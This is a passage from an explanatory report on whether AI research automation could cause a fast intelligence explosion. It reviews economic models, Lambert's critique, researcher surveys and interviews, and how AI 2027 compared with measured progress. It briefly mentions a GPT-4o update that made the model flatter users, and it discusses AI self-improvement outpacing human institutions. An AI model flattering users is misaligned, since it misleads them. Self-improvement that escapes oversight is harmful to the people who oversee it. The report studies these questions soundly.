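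Whitfill and Wu also use an elasticity of substitution to measure this, but between labour and computing power. If it is above 1, growing AI labour can keep speeding up research even if the number of chips stays the same. If it is below 1, the speedup from adding labour has a limit, as in Davidson's table, and progress could explode only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI.

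The first estimate is 2.58, well above the critical value. At that elasticity, when wages double relative to the price of computing power, companies use about six times as much computing power per employee. The second estimate, which replaces raw computing power with the number of experiments a company can run at nearly the size of its largest models, is −0.10. An elasticity cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

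The estimates conflict because computing power became cheaper while experiments near the frontier became more expensive. The companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computing power compared with staff. Judged by the price of computing power, this suggests that it can readily replace staff, since the companies bought much more of it as it became cheaper. But models grew so quickly that the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Judged by that cost, the same spending suggests that the companies could not do without these experiments, since they devoted more of their budgets to them even as they became more expensive.

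Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training, a ratio that The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. Under this assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments is the same for every company and year, and only headcount varies. They acknowledge that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong. The first rests on better data, but it fell to 0.89, below the critical value, when they calculated compute prices differently.

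Greenblatt argued that better research taste could get around the bottleneck. He guessed that the best employee of an AI company gets ten times as much out of the same computing power as a typical one. An AI two such gaps above the best employee would then get 100 times as much as that employee. The poll behind AI 2027's multiplier of 250 implied only about a tenfold gain for a similar jump. Both estimates depend on taste improving well beyond the human range, and Greenblatt's only evidence for this was that he saw no sign of it levelling off within that range.

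Better taste could help partly by making small experiments more informative. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a team that can reliably predict large-scale results from experiments a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many. If this skill stays constant, experiments still become a bottleneck as models grow, but the bottleneck eases if automated researchers keep improving at it. Researchers can already make some predictions from very small runs, but others fail because some good ideas look unimpressive at that size. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which brings large gains with a lot of computing power but relatively small ones with little.

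### Whether improvements get too hard to find

Even with enough chips, research may get harder faster than the AI workforce grows. This depends on *r*, the number of software doublings that each doubling of cumulative research effort brings.

In the simplest model, AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, so software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers. By the definition of *r*, each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. Since twice as many researchers are now doing the work, the time required changes by a factor of

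2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

At *r* = 1 the two effects cancel and every doubling takes equally long. At *r* = 1.2 each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last, so progress accelerates. At *r* = 0.8 each takes 1.19 times as long, so progress slows. The table shows the effect of *r* if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace of software progress. It leaves out any jump in speed when AI first takes over from a much smaller human staff.

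| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Doublings until progress is ten times faster | Time until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | never | never |
| 1.07 | 0.96 | 51 | 7.6 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 20 | 3.1 years |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 7 | 1.2 years |

An *r* above 1 is therefore not enough for a fast takeoff. Twenty doublings would make software a million times more efficient, and 51 would make it about two quadrillion times more so. Progress might well hit a physical limit first, and Chan and colleagues note that *r* must eventually fall below 1 for this reason.

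Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson now works, based much of its research on this condition. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Davidson concluded that software progress could plausibly keep accelerating without more hardware once AI did all the research. Another Forethought study, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulates what would happen next. It assumes that half of recent AI progress came from software and half from greater computing power, which it holds constant, so software has to improve twice as fast to keep overall progress at its old pace.

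The most quoted estimates of *r* come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), by Anson Ho and Whitfill for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Its central values for three fields are between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% ranges are 0.7 to 2.1 for computer vision, 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning and 1.1 to 3.2 for language models. The first two ranges include values at which progress would slow down. AI 2027's inputs imply an *r* of about 4, which is above all three ranges.

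Ho and Whitfill estimated research effort by counting the different people who had published papers in a field, which misses ideas the field borrows from its neighbours. Chan and colleagues describe three further problems. Computing power grew rapidly in the same years, so some of the gains credited to better software may have depended on more chips, which would make estimates of *r* too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, which would make them too low. Finally, the data measure how efficiently developers can train a model, while the size of an AI workforce depends on how efficiently they can run one.

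Another objection is that the estimates come from narrow fields, which may not represent AI research as a whole. Recognising images with less computing power is a much smaller goal than building a better researcher, and a field can make steady progress towards it without getting any closer to building one. The error could go in either direction, though. A narrow field may run out of good ideas sooner than a broad one, which would make the estimates too low for general AI research. Ho and Whitfill themselves wrote that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and asked for experiments to replace them.

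Chan and colleagues used averages of these estimates to calculate that progress would become ten times faster about 17 months after full automation, if no other bottleneck appeared. It would become a hundred times faster less than two months later, when software would be roughly 130,000 times more efficient than at the start. The inputs imply that doubling research effort makes progress about 2.6 times faster, which is generous because researchers who work in parallel usually duplicate some of each other's work. If doubling the effort only doubled the pace, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months with the same *r*.

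### The length of a training run

Each round of improvement takes at least as long as a training run, because the next generation of AI researchers does not exist until the run has finished. Suppose a new model takes nine months of research followed by a three-month run. If automated researchers did the research 100 times faster, the cycle would shrink from twelve months to just over three, less than a fourfold speed-up. In AI 2027, Agent-4 makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress each week. At that rate, a model that took three months to train would be about thirteen years' worth of progress behind by the time it was finished.

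A company could avoid much of this delay by starting new runs less often. Chan and colleagues mention that it could repeatedly improve one model after its main training. Forethought answers that better algorithms make training itself more efficient, so companies could keep shortening their runs. If training became ten times as efficient, a company could reach today's level in nine days instead of ninety.

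But a company can also use that gain to train a better model for the full ninety days, and the more of the gain it uses this way, the less it can shorten training. For progress to keep accelerating, each generation would have to be better than the last and take less time to train, which is possible if efficiency improves quickly enough. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how far either method could go.

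### Lambert's view from model training

Economists and forecasters produced most of these estimates. Nathan Lambert, a machine learning researcher, led post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant, for the Olmo models at the Allen Institute for AI. In *State of play of AI progress* (2025), an essay in his newsletter Interconnects, he called AI 2027's research speed-ups "very unlikely".

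Lambert's main reason was that machine learning research is messy. Researchers look through data, build intuitions and sometimes launch a "yolo run", a large, expensive training run based on little more than a hunch. While working on the model Tülu 3, Lambert and his colleagues found that a small set of artificial examples meant to teach it to follow instructions also improved its mathematics and reasoning. He called this a lucky find, and doubted that an AI rewarded for raising a particular score would make such discoveries or would have decided to train GPT-3.

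He thought the AI systems that most exceeded human ability, such as DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, had learned in closed settings with a single task. Training a language model is not closed in this way. An automated researcher can see whether a model's error rate has fallen, but he did not think such easily measured goals were the main limit on progress. He also cited OpenAI's trouble with an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, and doubted that an AI supervisor would notice a problem like that.

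Rapidly rising test scores did not change his mind. He wrote that laboratories treat popular benchmarks as training goals and pay up to millions of dollars for new data that looks practically identical to the benchmark questions. A steep rise on one test may therefore mean that researchers chose to work on it. He expected AI to become more reliable at a widening range of tasks without becoming vastly superhuman at any of them.

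He also thought recent progress depended too much on growing computing power for AI to sustain it alone. Companies are short of chips and would be reluctant to give billions of dollars' worth to automated researchers. He suggested watching the share of computing power that goes to research instead of to serving customers, arguing that companies would give research priority if it really fed back into faster progress.

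Some of this is compatible with AI 2027, which reserves the multiplier of 25 for a system that matches the best human researchers at everything, including hunches. Lambert's objection is strongest as a reason to doubt that current training methods will lead to such a system. His argument about budgets is weaker, because companies now divide their chips based on what research yields when people direct it. A company with much better automated researchers might divide them very differently.

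By March 2026, Lambert accepted that AI tools were transforming research and engineering jobs. In *Lossy self-improvement*, he argued that self-improvement was real but would not lead to a fast takeoff. He wrote that recursive self-improvement requires models to keep producing better models, each generation to bring larger gains than the last, and the process not to lose efficiency. He expected friction to undermine all three requirements, with more "loss and repetition" as companies add agents and computing power. He thought progress would look more linear than exponential in retrospect.

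Several quantities in the economic models represent the friction Lambert describes. Repeated work lowers the benefit of adding researchers, and growing difficulty lowers *r*. Lambert gave no numbers for either effect, so his essay is mainly evidence of what an experienced model trainer expects. His experience comes from open models built with far fewer chips than frontier labs have, and he had not seen those labs' internal systems at work.

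### Whether the feedback loop is strong enough yet

Most of the estimates of *r* describe what would happen after AI had taken over all research. Tadepalli asked whether AI was improving fast enough to start an explosion while people still did part of the work. In his model, AI can improve in capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do, and in efficiency, which is how much research it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

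He argues that older models wrongly treat efficiency and capability as interchangeable. They imply that some number of first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, as in Newman's argument. If only capability improves, a fixed number of chips must cover more and more tasks. An explosion therefore requires the returns on both to exceed 1.

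Tadepalli used METR's time horizons to estimate the returns on capability at 3.45, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22. For efficiency, he relied mostly on earlier studies and obtained 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. When he simulated the uncertainty in all the inputs, an explosion occurred in 49% of runs. The speed of efficiency progress mattered more than all the other inputs combined. An explosion occurred in 85% of the runs in the fastest fifth for efficiency progress and in none of those in the slowest fifth. Published estimates of that speed differ by a factor of ten.

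Tadepalli's 49% is the probability of any acceleration that sustains itself without more chips or people, not just a fast takeoff. At returns of 1.07, that acceleration would be very slow, as the earlier table shows. He also leaves out computing power for experiments, the bottleneck that Greenblatt took most seriously.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by the economist Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors, including Whitfill and Wu, applies a similar test to the productivity gains that AI has already brought to research. It examines at what point AI could keep accelerating progress without any growth in human labour or in computing power for training. According to Chan and colleagues, who rely on the paper for their own assessment, the gains had not yet reached that point, but those from newer systems were probably approaching it. A firmer answer would require knowing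 how companies divide their research spending among staff, experiments and running AI researchers, and only the companies have much of that information.

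## What interviews and surveys of researchers found

Researchers such as Lambert and Greenblatt have explained their views on takeoff in detail, but their essays don't show how common those views are. Several groups have interviewed or surveyed larger numbers of researchers. Much of this work predates AI 2027, so it shows what researchers already believed, but not whether the scenario changed their minds.

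### Opinion before AI 2027

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has questioned authors from leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked how likely an argument for an intelligence explosion was to be broadly correct. The argument is that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, technology will advance faster, including AI itself, and in less than five years this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster. Of the 299 researchers who answered, 29% thought the argument likely or quite likely to be correct, 24% gave it about an even chance, and 47% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

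Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked researchers about the argument that automating research would speed up AI progress, which does not require any program to rewrite its own code. The questions have barely changed, and the median answer on whether the argument is right was "about even chance" in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The share of researchers who gave it at least an even chance was 54% in 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, and 53% in 2023. About half of the respondents therefore took the mechanism seriously years before it appeared in AI 2027.

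They were much less inclined to expect fast results. AI Impacts asked other participants what would happen once machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a milestone it calls high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, compared the median answers from three editions:

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
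|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the intelligence explosion argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Chance of dramatically faster technological progress within 2 years of HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The same within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of AI vastly better than humans at all professions within 2 years of HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

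The question closest to fast takeoff was whether AI would become vastly better than humans within two years of HLMI, and the median researcher gave this a 10% chance. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected superintelligence about a year after the superhuman coder. The figures aren't directly comparable, because HLMI includes physical work and would probably arrive later than a superhuman coder, but the difference in outlook is large.

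The median answers about what would happen after HLMI were the same in 2022 and 2023, although researchers came to expect HLMI sooner. Their combined forecast gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2060 in the 2022 survey, and by 2047 in the 2023 survey, which followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Researchers apparently took the new systems as a reason to expect advanced AI sooner, but not as a reason to think it would then improve faster. The medians are round numbers and could hide small shifts. The survey's lead author, Katja Grace, also explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the search for participants widened from two publication venues to six in 2023.

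Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, despite a $50 reward, and those with more than 1,000 citations were about two thirds as likely to respond as the average person contacted. Seniority made little difference to answers about human extinction, which makes it somewhat less likely that the lower response rate among highly cited researchers skewed those results. With 299 answers, random error alone could also move a result like the 53% by about six points in either direction.

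A fourth edition of the AI Impacts survey came out in September 2026, but its answers also predate AI 2027. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts collected them in December 2024. By then the date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had moved to 2042. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, had risen from 5% to 10% in a year. AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses and thought staff at frontier labs were probably under-represented, because their companies now publish less at the venues it uses to compile its list of researchers.

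The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a panel report on the future of the field in March 2025, a month before AI 2027 appeared (AAAI, 2025). The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that 24 experienced researchers wrote it and that 475 people, about two thirds of them academics, answered an accompanying survey. According to a LessWrong note by van der Weij (*Teun van der Weij's Shortform*), 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

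This result is weaker evidence against AI 2027 than it looks, because OpenBrain's superhuman coder depends on two new methods that Agent-2 helps to find. A researcher could agree with the 76% and still expect automated research to discover whatever is missing. But anyone who thinks current methods are inadequate also has reason to doubt, as Lambert did, that they will produce a system able to start that research.

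Field and colleagues describe two small interview studies that asked more directly about research automation. In 2024 Owen interviewed eight researchers for Epoch AI about the tasks involved in AI research and when AI might be able to do them. Leibowich, Jurkovic and Davidson asked five researchers to imagine that AI had fully automated AI research, then discussed what would still slow progress and where AI labour would help most. Because the second study assumed full automation, it is useful for finding bottlenecks but can't show how many researchers expect full automation.

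### The interviews of 2025

Field and colleagues carried out the most detailed study of researchers' views in August and September 2025, four to five months after AI 2027 appeared. They found seven of their 25 participants by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, and eight through conference workshops. They found the other ten through recommendations and contacts made in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, which trains AI safety researchers and funded the study.

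Seven participants worked at frontier labs, and four others had previously worked at one. Nine were at universities, including three professors and five PhD students. The remaining five came from other companies and nonprofits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

Field and colleagues' sample does not represent AI researchers as a whole, although they deliberately included people with contrary opinions. Researchers who have published on recursive self-improvement, or whom colleagues recommend for having thought deeply about it, are more likely than most to take the subject seriously. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words.

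Seventeen of the 25 researchers described a similar path to automated research, close to the sequence in AI 2027. AI tools first make human researchers faster, then take over parts of projects under human direction, and eventually run whole research cycles themselves. One researcher at a frontier lab thought a model that was really good at coding would already be almost very good at machine learning research. Newman had expected the step from coding to research to be much harder.

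Twenty participants named research automation as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other AI risk worse by speeding up progress in general. In 17 interviews, participants worried that laws, institutions and human understanding would fall behind. Six mentioned the danger that whoever automated research first could gain a lead nobody else could close.

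None of these worries requires a takeoff lasting months. Field and colleagues also asked about a broad class of systems, which only had to "meaningfully contribute" to the development of frontier models. They adapted this from a stricter definition by Eth, which required a system to be able to replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. A participant could therefore consider research automation an urgent risk while expecting it to speed up progress only moderately.

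Only two of the 25 participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could achieve recursive self-improvement, but 16 expressed technical doubts about explosive growth. Since 20 named research automation as a leading risk, at least 11 must have both named that risk and expressed such doubts. Treating concern about automated research as belief in fast takeoff would misclassify these people, or at least overstate their certainty.

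Participants raised several of the bottlenecks that economists and forecasters had tried to measure. Computing power came up in 11 interviews, although some participants saw it as an engineering problem that companies could solve by building more capacity. Five participants thought a lack of good data could limit progress.

In 15 interviews, researchers distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out. Both optimists and sceptics did so, and they often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the hard part was judging ideas, since an AI can easily produce thousands of proposals. A PhD student pointed out that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while machine learning models tend to learn what is typical of their data. Even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell which ideas will matter.

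A researcher at a frontier lab was more optimistic about the same problem. The researcher thought self-improvement required a model that could evaluate and rank its own answers, which models had been unable to do until fairly recently. Once models could do this well enough, in this researcher's view, the shortage of human time would stop holding research back. Another lab researcher rejected the idea of a sudden start and expected AI's contribution to research to keep growing gradually.

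Nearly all of Field and colleagues' participants were willing to discuss an intelligence explosion as the natural consequence of automating AI research, but they differed widely over when it would happen and how quickly. Field and colleagues do not report how many expected takeoff to last months, years or decades, and the definition of an intelligence explosion they gave every participant contains no timescale.

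The interviewers also asked what evidence would change participants' minds. The most common answer was coding ability, and several people cited METR's time horizons. One lab researcher assumed for planning purposes that horizons would keep doubling every four months, and thought a 40-hour horizon might be five doublings away, which would put it around spring 2027.

Others wanted to see AI do research. A PhD student's example was an AI proposing a new approach to post-training and showing that it worked on a model with around 30 billion parameters. A researcher at a nonprofit would be impressed if an AI trained a smaller model almost entirely by itself, even unreliably. A researcher at a large technology company wanted to see AI systems judge the quality of ideas in an area outside their training data. These answers suggest that new capabilities could persuade researchers, but they give little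 indication of whether a better argument could, because the interviewers asked specifically for things that people might observe.

The exact counts are uncertain. The first author devised the categories alone, and for some of the counts the researchers used Anthropic's model Claude to classify each transcript. No second person coded the interviews independently, so Field and colleagues could not measure how often two readers would agree. According to the paper's abstract, 17 of 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the most capable research systems for themselves, but the results section gives the figure as half of the 20 people who answered clearly. One passage counts two people who dismissed recursive self-improvement, while another says all but one accepted that it was possible. The large majorities are probably real despite such discrepancies, but a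 difference of two or three people between groups means very little.

### Why frontier labs and universities disagree

Researchers at frontier labs mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvements. Academics were more divided, and several thought fundamental obstacles remained. One professor, however, saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and described AI research as largely an enormous search through the choices involved in training a model.

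All participants at frontier labs said they regularly discussed recursive self-improvement at work, and some said their leaders encouraged it. Many academics had barely considered it. One PhD student doubted that most AI researchers thought about the problem.

Participants suggested several reasons for the difference. Lab researchers stressed their direct experience of rapid progress. One former lab researcher said people inside the companies remember what systems could do two and four years earlier, and also remember the arguments that progress would stop, which "just turned out to be false". Academics may use the same products, but they have not watched several generations of models develop inside a lab.

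Other explanations give less reason to trust the labs' view. People who already believe in rapid AI progress are more likely to leave a university for a frontier lab, so lab researchers may have held this view before they joined. The companies also depend on investors, which gives them an incentive to exaggerate what their systems can do now and will do soon.

Academics face their own pressures to sound skeptical. They remember decades in which AI fell short of its promises, and peer review rewards them for finding faults. A professor said academics take a lack of criticism as a sign of ignorance. One PhD student thought that anyone who brought up an intelligence explosion risked a reputation as "a bit of a crackpot". A lab researcher said academics feared losing funding. If these accounts are right, some academics may consider fast takeoff more plausible than they admit in public, and anonymous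 interviews like these are a better way to find out than published essays.

Field and colleagues interviewed each person only once, so it is hard to tell which of these explanations matters most. Selection would explain much of the gap if lab researchers believed in rapid progress before they were hired, but experience or social pressure would be a better explanation if they changed their minds at the labs. The four former lab researchers, who had seen frontier development up close but no longer worked for the companies, had mixed opinions on the path to automated research. This is weak evidence against the idea that direct experience convinces everyone, because people with doubts may also be more likely to leave, and four people are too few to settle the question.

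The gap could also widen if companies stop releasing their best research systems. Participants in 12 interviews argued that a company would keep such a system to itself to avoid helping competitors. Participants in 10 mentioned that serving customers uses chips that could run research instead. One former lab researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do AI research worth $1 million in salaries, which would make it wasteful to use that computing power for customers.

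Ten participants, however, pointed to the companies' need for money. The startup founder thought people overestimated how much labs would keep secret, because the labs need to raise perhaps another $20 billion a year and must show investors growing revenue. If the founder is wrong, academics will have to judge automated research from systems weaker than those the labs use.

There is much less evidence about researchers outside the United States. A professor at a Chinese university told Field and colleagues that when the professor discussed an intelligence explosion on the social network Weibo, readers considered it impossible or many years away. The professor said Chinese AI companies were mainly interested in useful products and profit. Participants with knowledge of Germany and the United Kingdom reported similar scepticism, and one PhD student contrasted it with a completely different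 mindset in Silicon Valley. Field and colleagues call these comparisons speculative. The comparisons rest on a few people's impressions of their colleagues, and Weibo readers are not necessarily researchers.

### How the wording changes the answers

Researchers' answers can depend heavily on the question's wording. AI Impacts asks some participants when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. An occupation consists of tasks, so the answers should be close. In 2023, researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116, a difference of 69 years. In December 2024, the gap was still 56 years.

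Grace and colleagues accept that such effects are a reason to doubt the forecasts' accuracy. They cite a study in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. Participants gave far lower estimates if they first saw examples of events with very low odds, and answers to different versions of the question differed by a factor of nearly a million. Grace and colleagues thought that AI researchers might be less susceptible to these effects because of their quantitative training.

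The form of the question may also have affected answers about the intelligence explosion. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, about half of researchers gave the argument for an intelligence explosion at least an even chance of being "broadly correct", but the median probability given to dramatically faster progress within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 20%. The two questions covered different timescales and had different respondents, because AI Impacts gave each participant only one of them. But it may also be easier to agree that an argument is broadly correct than to put a probability on the event it predicts.

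The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, had trouble with wording in its own expert survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports results from monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and people who work in technology. Because the panel isn't limited to machine learning researchers, its averages can't show what the people who build AI systems believe.

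The panel considered a "rapid" scenario for 2030 in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's ...* (2025), a critic pointed out that the institute had instead asked panel members to estimate what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the world most resembled the rapid scenario.

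Suppose one expert is certain that progress by 2030 will be ambiguous and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. Another thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that the whole panel will call it rapid, and that otherwise nobody will. Both would answer 23%, though the first sees no chance of unmistakably rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording in its report and in *Introducing LEAP*, apparently with some help from titotal, the physicist who had criticised the AI 2027 timelines model.

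The panel has continued into 2026. Portfolio reports that the panel's median expert expects much less progress than the leaders of frontier labs do, a split similar to the one Field and colleagues found. Part of this difference, though, could come from the economists on the panel, or from differences between executives' views and those of their own researchers.

In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked researchers more directly about recursive self-improvement. It surveyed 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI, according to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech. The survey described recursive self-improvement as an AI system helping to create a better version of itself, which could then continue the process with little human intervention. About 26% said this ability already existed, another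 21% expected it within two years, and only 3% thought it would never exist.

This suggests that recursive self-improvement had become an ordinary idea for many researchers by late 2026, but it isn't evidence that they expected a fast takeoff. A system that helps train its successor fits the description even if it speeds up research only slightly. About 52% of the same researchers thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough. Around 6% said superintelligence already existed, so at least some respondents must have interpreted the terms loosely. In a sample of 103, random error alone could put a result of 26% off by eight or nine points. The poll also can't show a trend, because AI Impacts had not asked the same question earlier.

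AI Impacts has always described research automation in its question about the intelligence explosion, and Field and colleagues gave all their participants the same definitions. Neither study can therefore separate the effect of research automation on belief in fast takeoff from a general willingness to believe in rapid progress. To test whether research automation makes fast takeoff more believable than the older story of a self-rewriting program, a study could describe one version to half of a group of researchers and the other version to the rest, then ask everyone how long takeoff would last.

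Field and colleagues planned to ask participants whether they had read AI 2027 and how its picture of AI speeding up research compared with their own expectations. They write that scenarios like it have gained traction among AI researchers, but they don't report how many of the 25 participants had read it or what those who had thought of it.

The question may also have influenced participants' later answers. Interviewers asked it before the questions about an intelligence explosion and about risk, and they had a summary ready for anyone who did not know the scenario. Hearing about the scenario first may have made its outcome seem more likely, much as added detail made a statement seem more likely in the Linda experiment that Marcus cited.

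## How the scenario compared with measured progress

AI 2027 begins in mid-2025, so readers could soon check it against events. But companies and researchers mostly measured how much code AI wrote or how many tasks it completed, which doesn't show whether AI progress itself sped up, as a takeoff requires. A company could let AI write nearly all of its code and still advance at its old pace if its staff spent the saved time waiting for experiments to finish.

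### Developers who felt faster than they were

In July 2025, METR published *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025), a randomised trial of AI coding tools. The 16 participants were developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 tasks their projects needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or disallow AI. When AI was allowed, most of them used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

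The developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by about 20%.

The trial covered only sixteen people, all working on code they knew intimately, and an assistant is least useful to people with that knowledge. AI 2027 had also predicted that the agents of mid-2025 would do many tasks badly. The trial was harder to reconcile with the timelines model's assumption that AI was already speeding up algorithmic progress by about 10% in early 2025. It also gave readers a reason to distrust employees' impressions of their own speed, the source of many later figures on research automation.

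Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that a follow-up in February 2026 found AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought these figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study that would sometimes forbid it.

Self-reports were higher. METR (2026) surveyed people on how much AI had increased the value of their work. Respondents estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed.

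### Later dates and a grade of 65%

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the model that titotal and Johnson had criticised with a new one, which produced later dates. Its main milestone was the automated coder, an AI so useful for coding that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. Kokotajlo's median for this milestone was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032.

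In January 2026, The Guardian reported on the change, and news sites in other countries picked up the story. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 ran the headline *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* ("The end is coming later, AI will no longer destroy the world soon"). In Croatia, tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?* reported that a man who had warned of the end of the world by 2027 had changed his mind. Both articles gave 2034 as the new forecast for superintelligence.

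Kokotajlo had moved his dates later, but he had not predicted that the world would end in 2027. In a post on X that both articles quoted, he wrote that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario, and that the authors' forecasts, already later than 2027 when they published it, were now a little later still. The articles mentioned that 2027 had been only the most likely year, but the headlines left this out. The authors then published an analysis of how their views had changed since the scenario came out.

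Malcolm Murray, a risk management specialist who helped write the International AI Safety Report, told The Guardian that many other people had moved their forecasts later as they saw how uneven AI's performance was. He thought AI would need many more practical skills for a scenario like AI 2027 to happen, and that real-world inertia would delay complete societal change. That inertia matters less for the start of the scenario's takeoff, which happens inside one company.

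In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated a pace for each numerical prediction, where 1 means that events moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. For instance, AI 2027 had OpenAI's valuation reach $500 billion in June 2025, two months after the scenario came out. It took about six months, which is a pace of roughly a third.

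| AI 2027's prediction for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI's valuation reaches $500 billion in June | It did so by October |
| 80% time horizon follows a typical path from the April 2025 model to a 2027 superhuman coder | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
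| Companies carry out much larger training runs | Probably none substantially larger than that of GPT-4.5, released in February 2025 |
| AI speeds up software research | Less than predicted, because the authors lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start |

Lifland and Kokotajlo first combined the predictions within each category, then averaged the categories. This put real progress at 58% to 66% of the scenario's pace, depending on the kind of average, which they summarised as roughly 65%. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%, but they considered this a worse indicator. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, such as the prediction that programmers would value agents but few people would use them for personal errands.

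The row on software research is the most relevant to takeoff and the least certain, because nobody had measured AI's effect on the pace of research inside the companies. Revenue and valuations are better evidence of what customers and investors expect than of how fast research is moving.

Slower progress delays the takeoff and lengthens it. In the scenario, the takeoff runs from about 21 to 32 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would run from 32 to 49 months, or from December 2027 to May 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly, so they adjusted the dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030, a two-year span at the slow end of a fast takeoff. This calculation assumes that progress stays at the same fraction of the scenario's pace, although the scenario is mainly a claim about how the pace will change.

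By July 2026 the authors had more data and put the pace nearer 75%. In August they gave a range of 70% to 90%.

### Longer tasks and earlier dates

Before the grade improved, the forecasts had already begun to shift to earlier dates, mainly because of METR's time horizons. METR measures these on three sets of tasks, ranging from single steps that take a person a second to research engineering problems that can take an expert eight hours. In May 2025, *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, a post on the blog Second Thoughts, argued that METR's results were evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. Horizons grow about 3.3-fold a year at the long-run rate of one doubling every seven months.

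In January 2026, METR published *Time Horizon 1.1*, which added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. METR now estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, a pace that would multiply them by about 17 in a year. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, suggested that this pace came from companies rapidly increasing the share of computing power they used for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and that growth would slow once that share was large.

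| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

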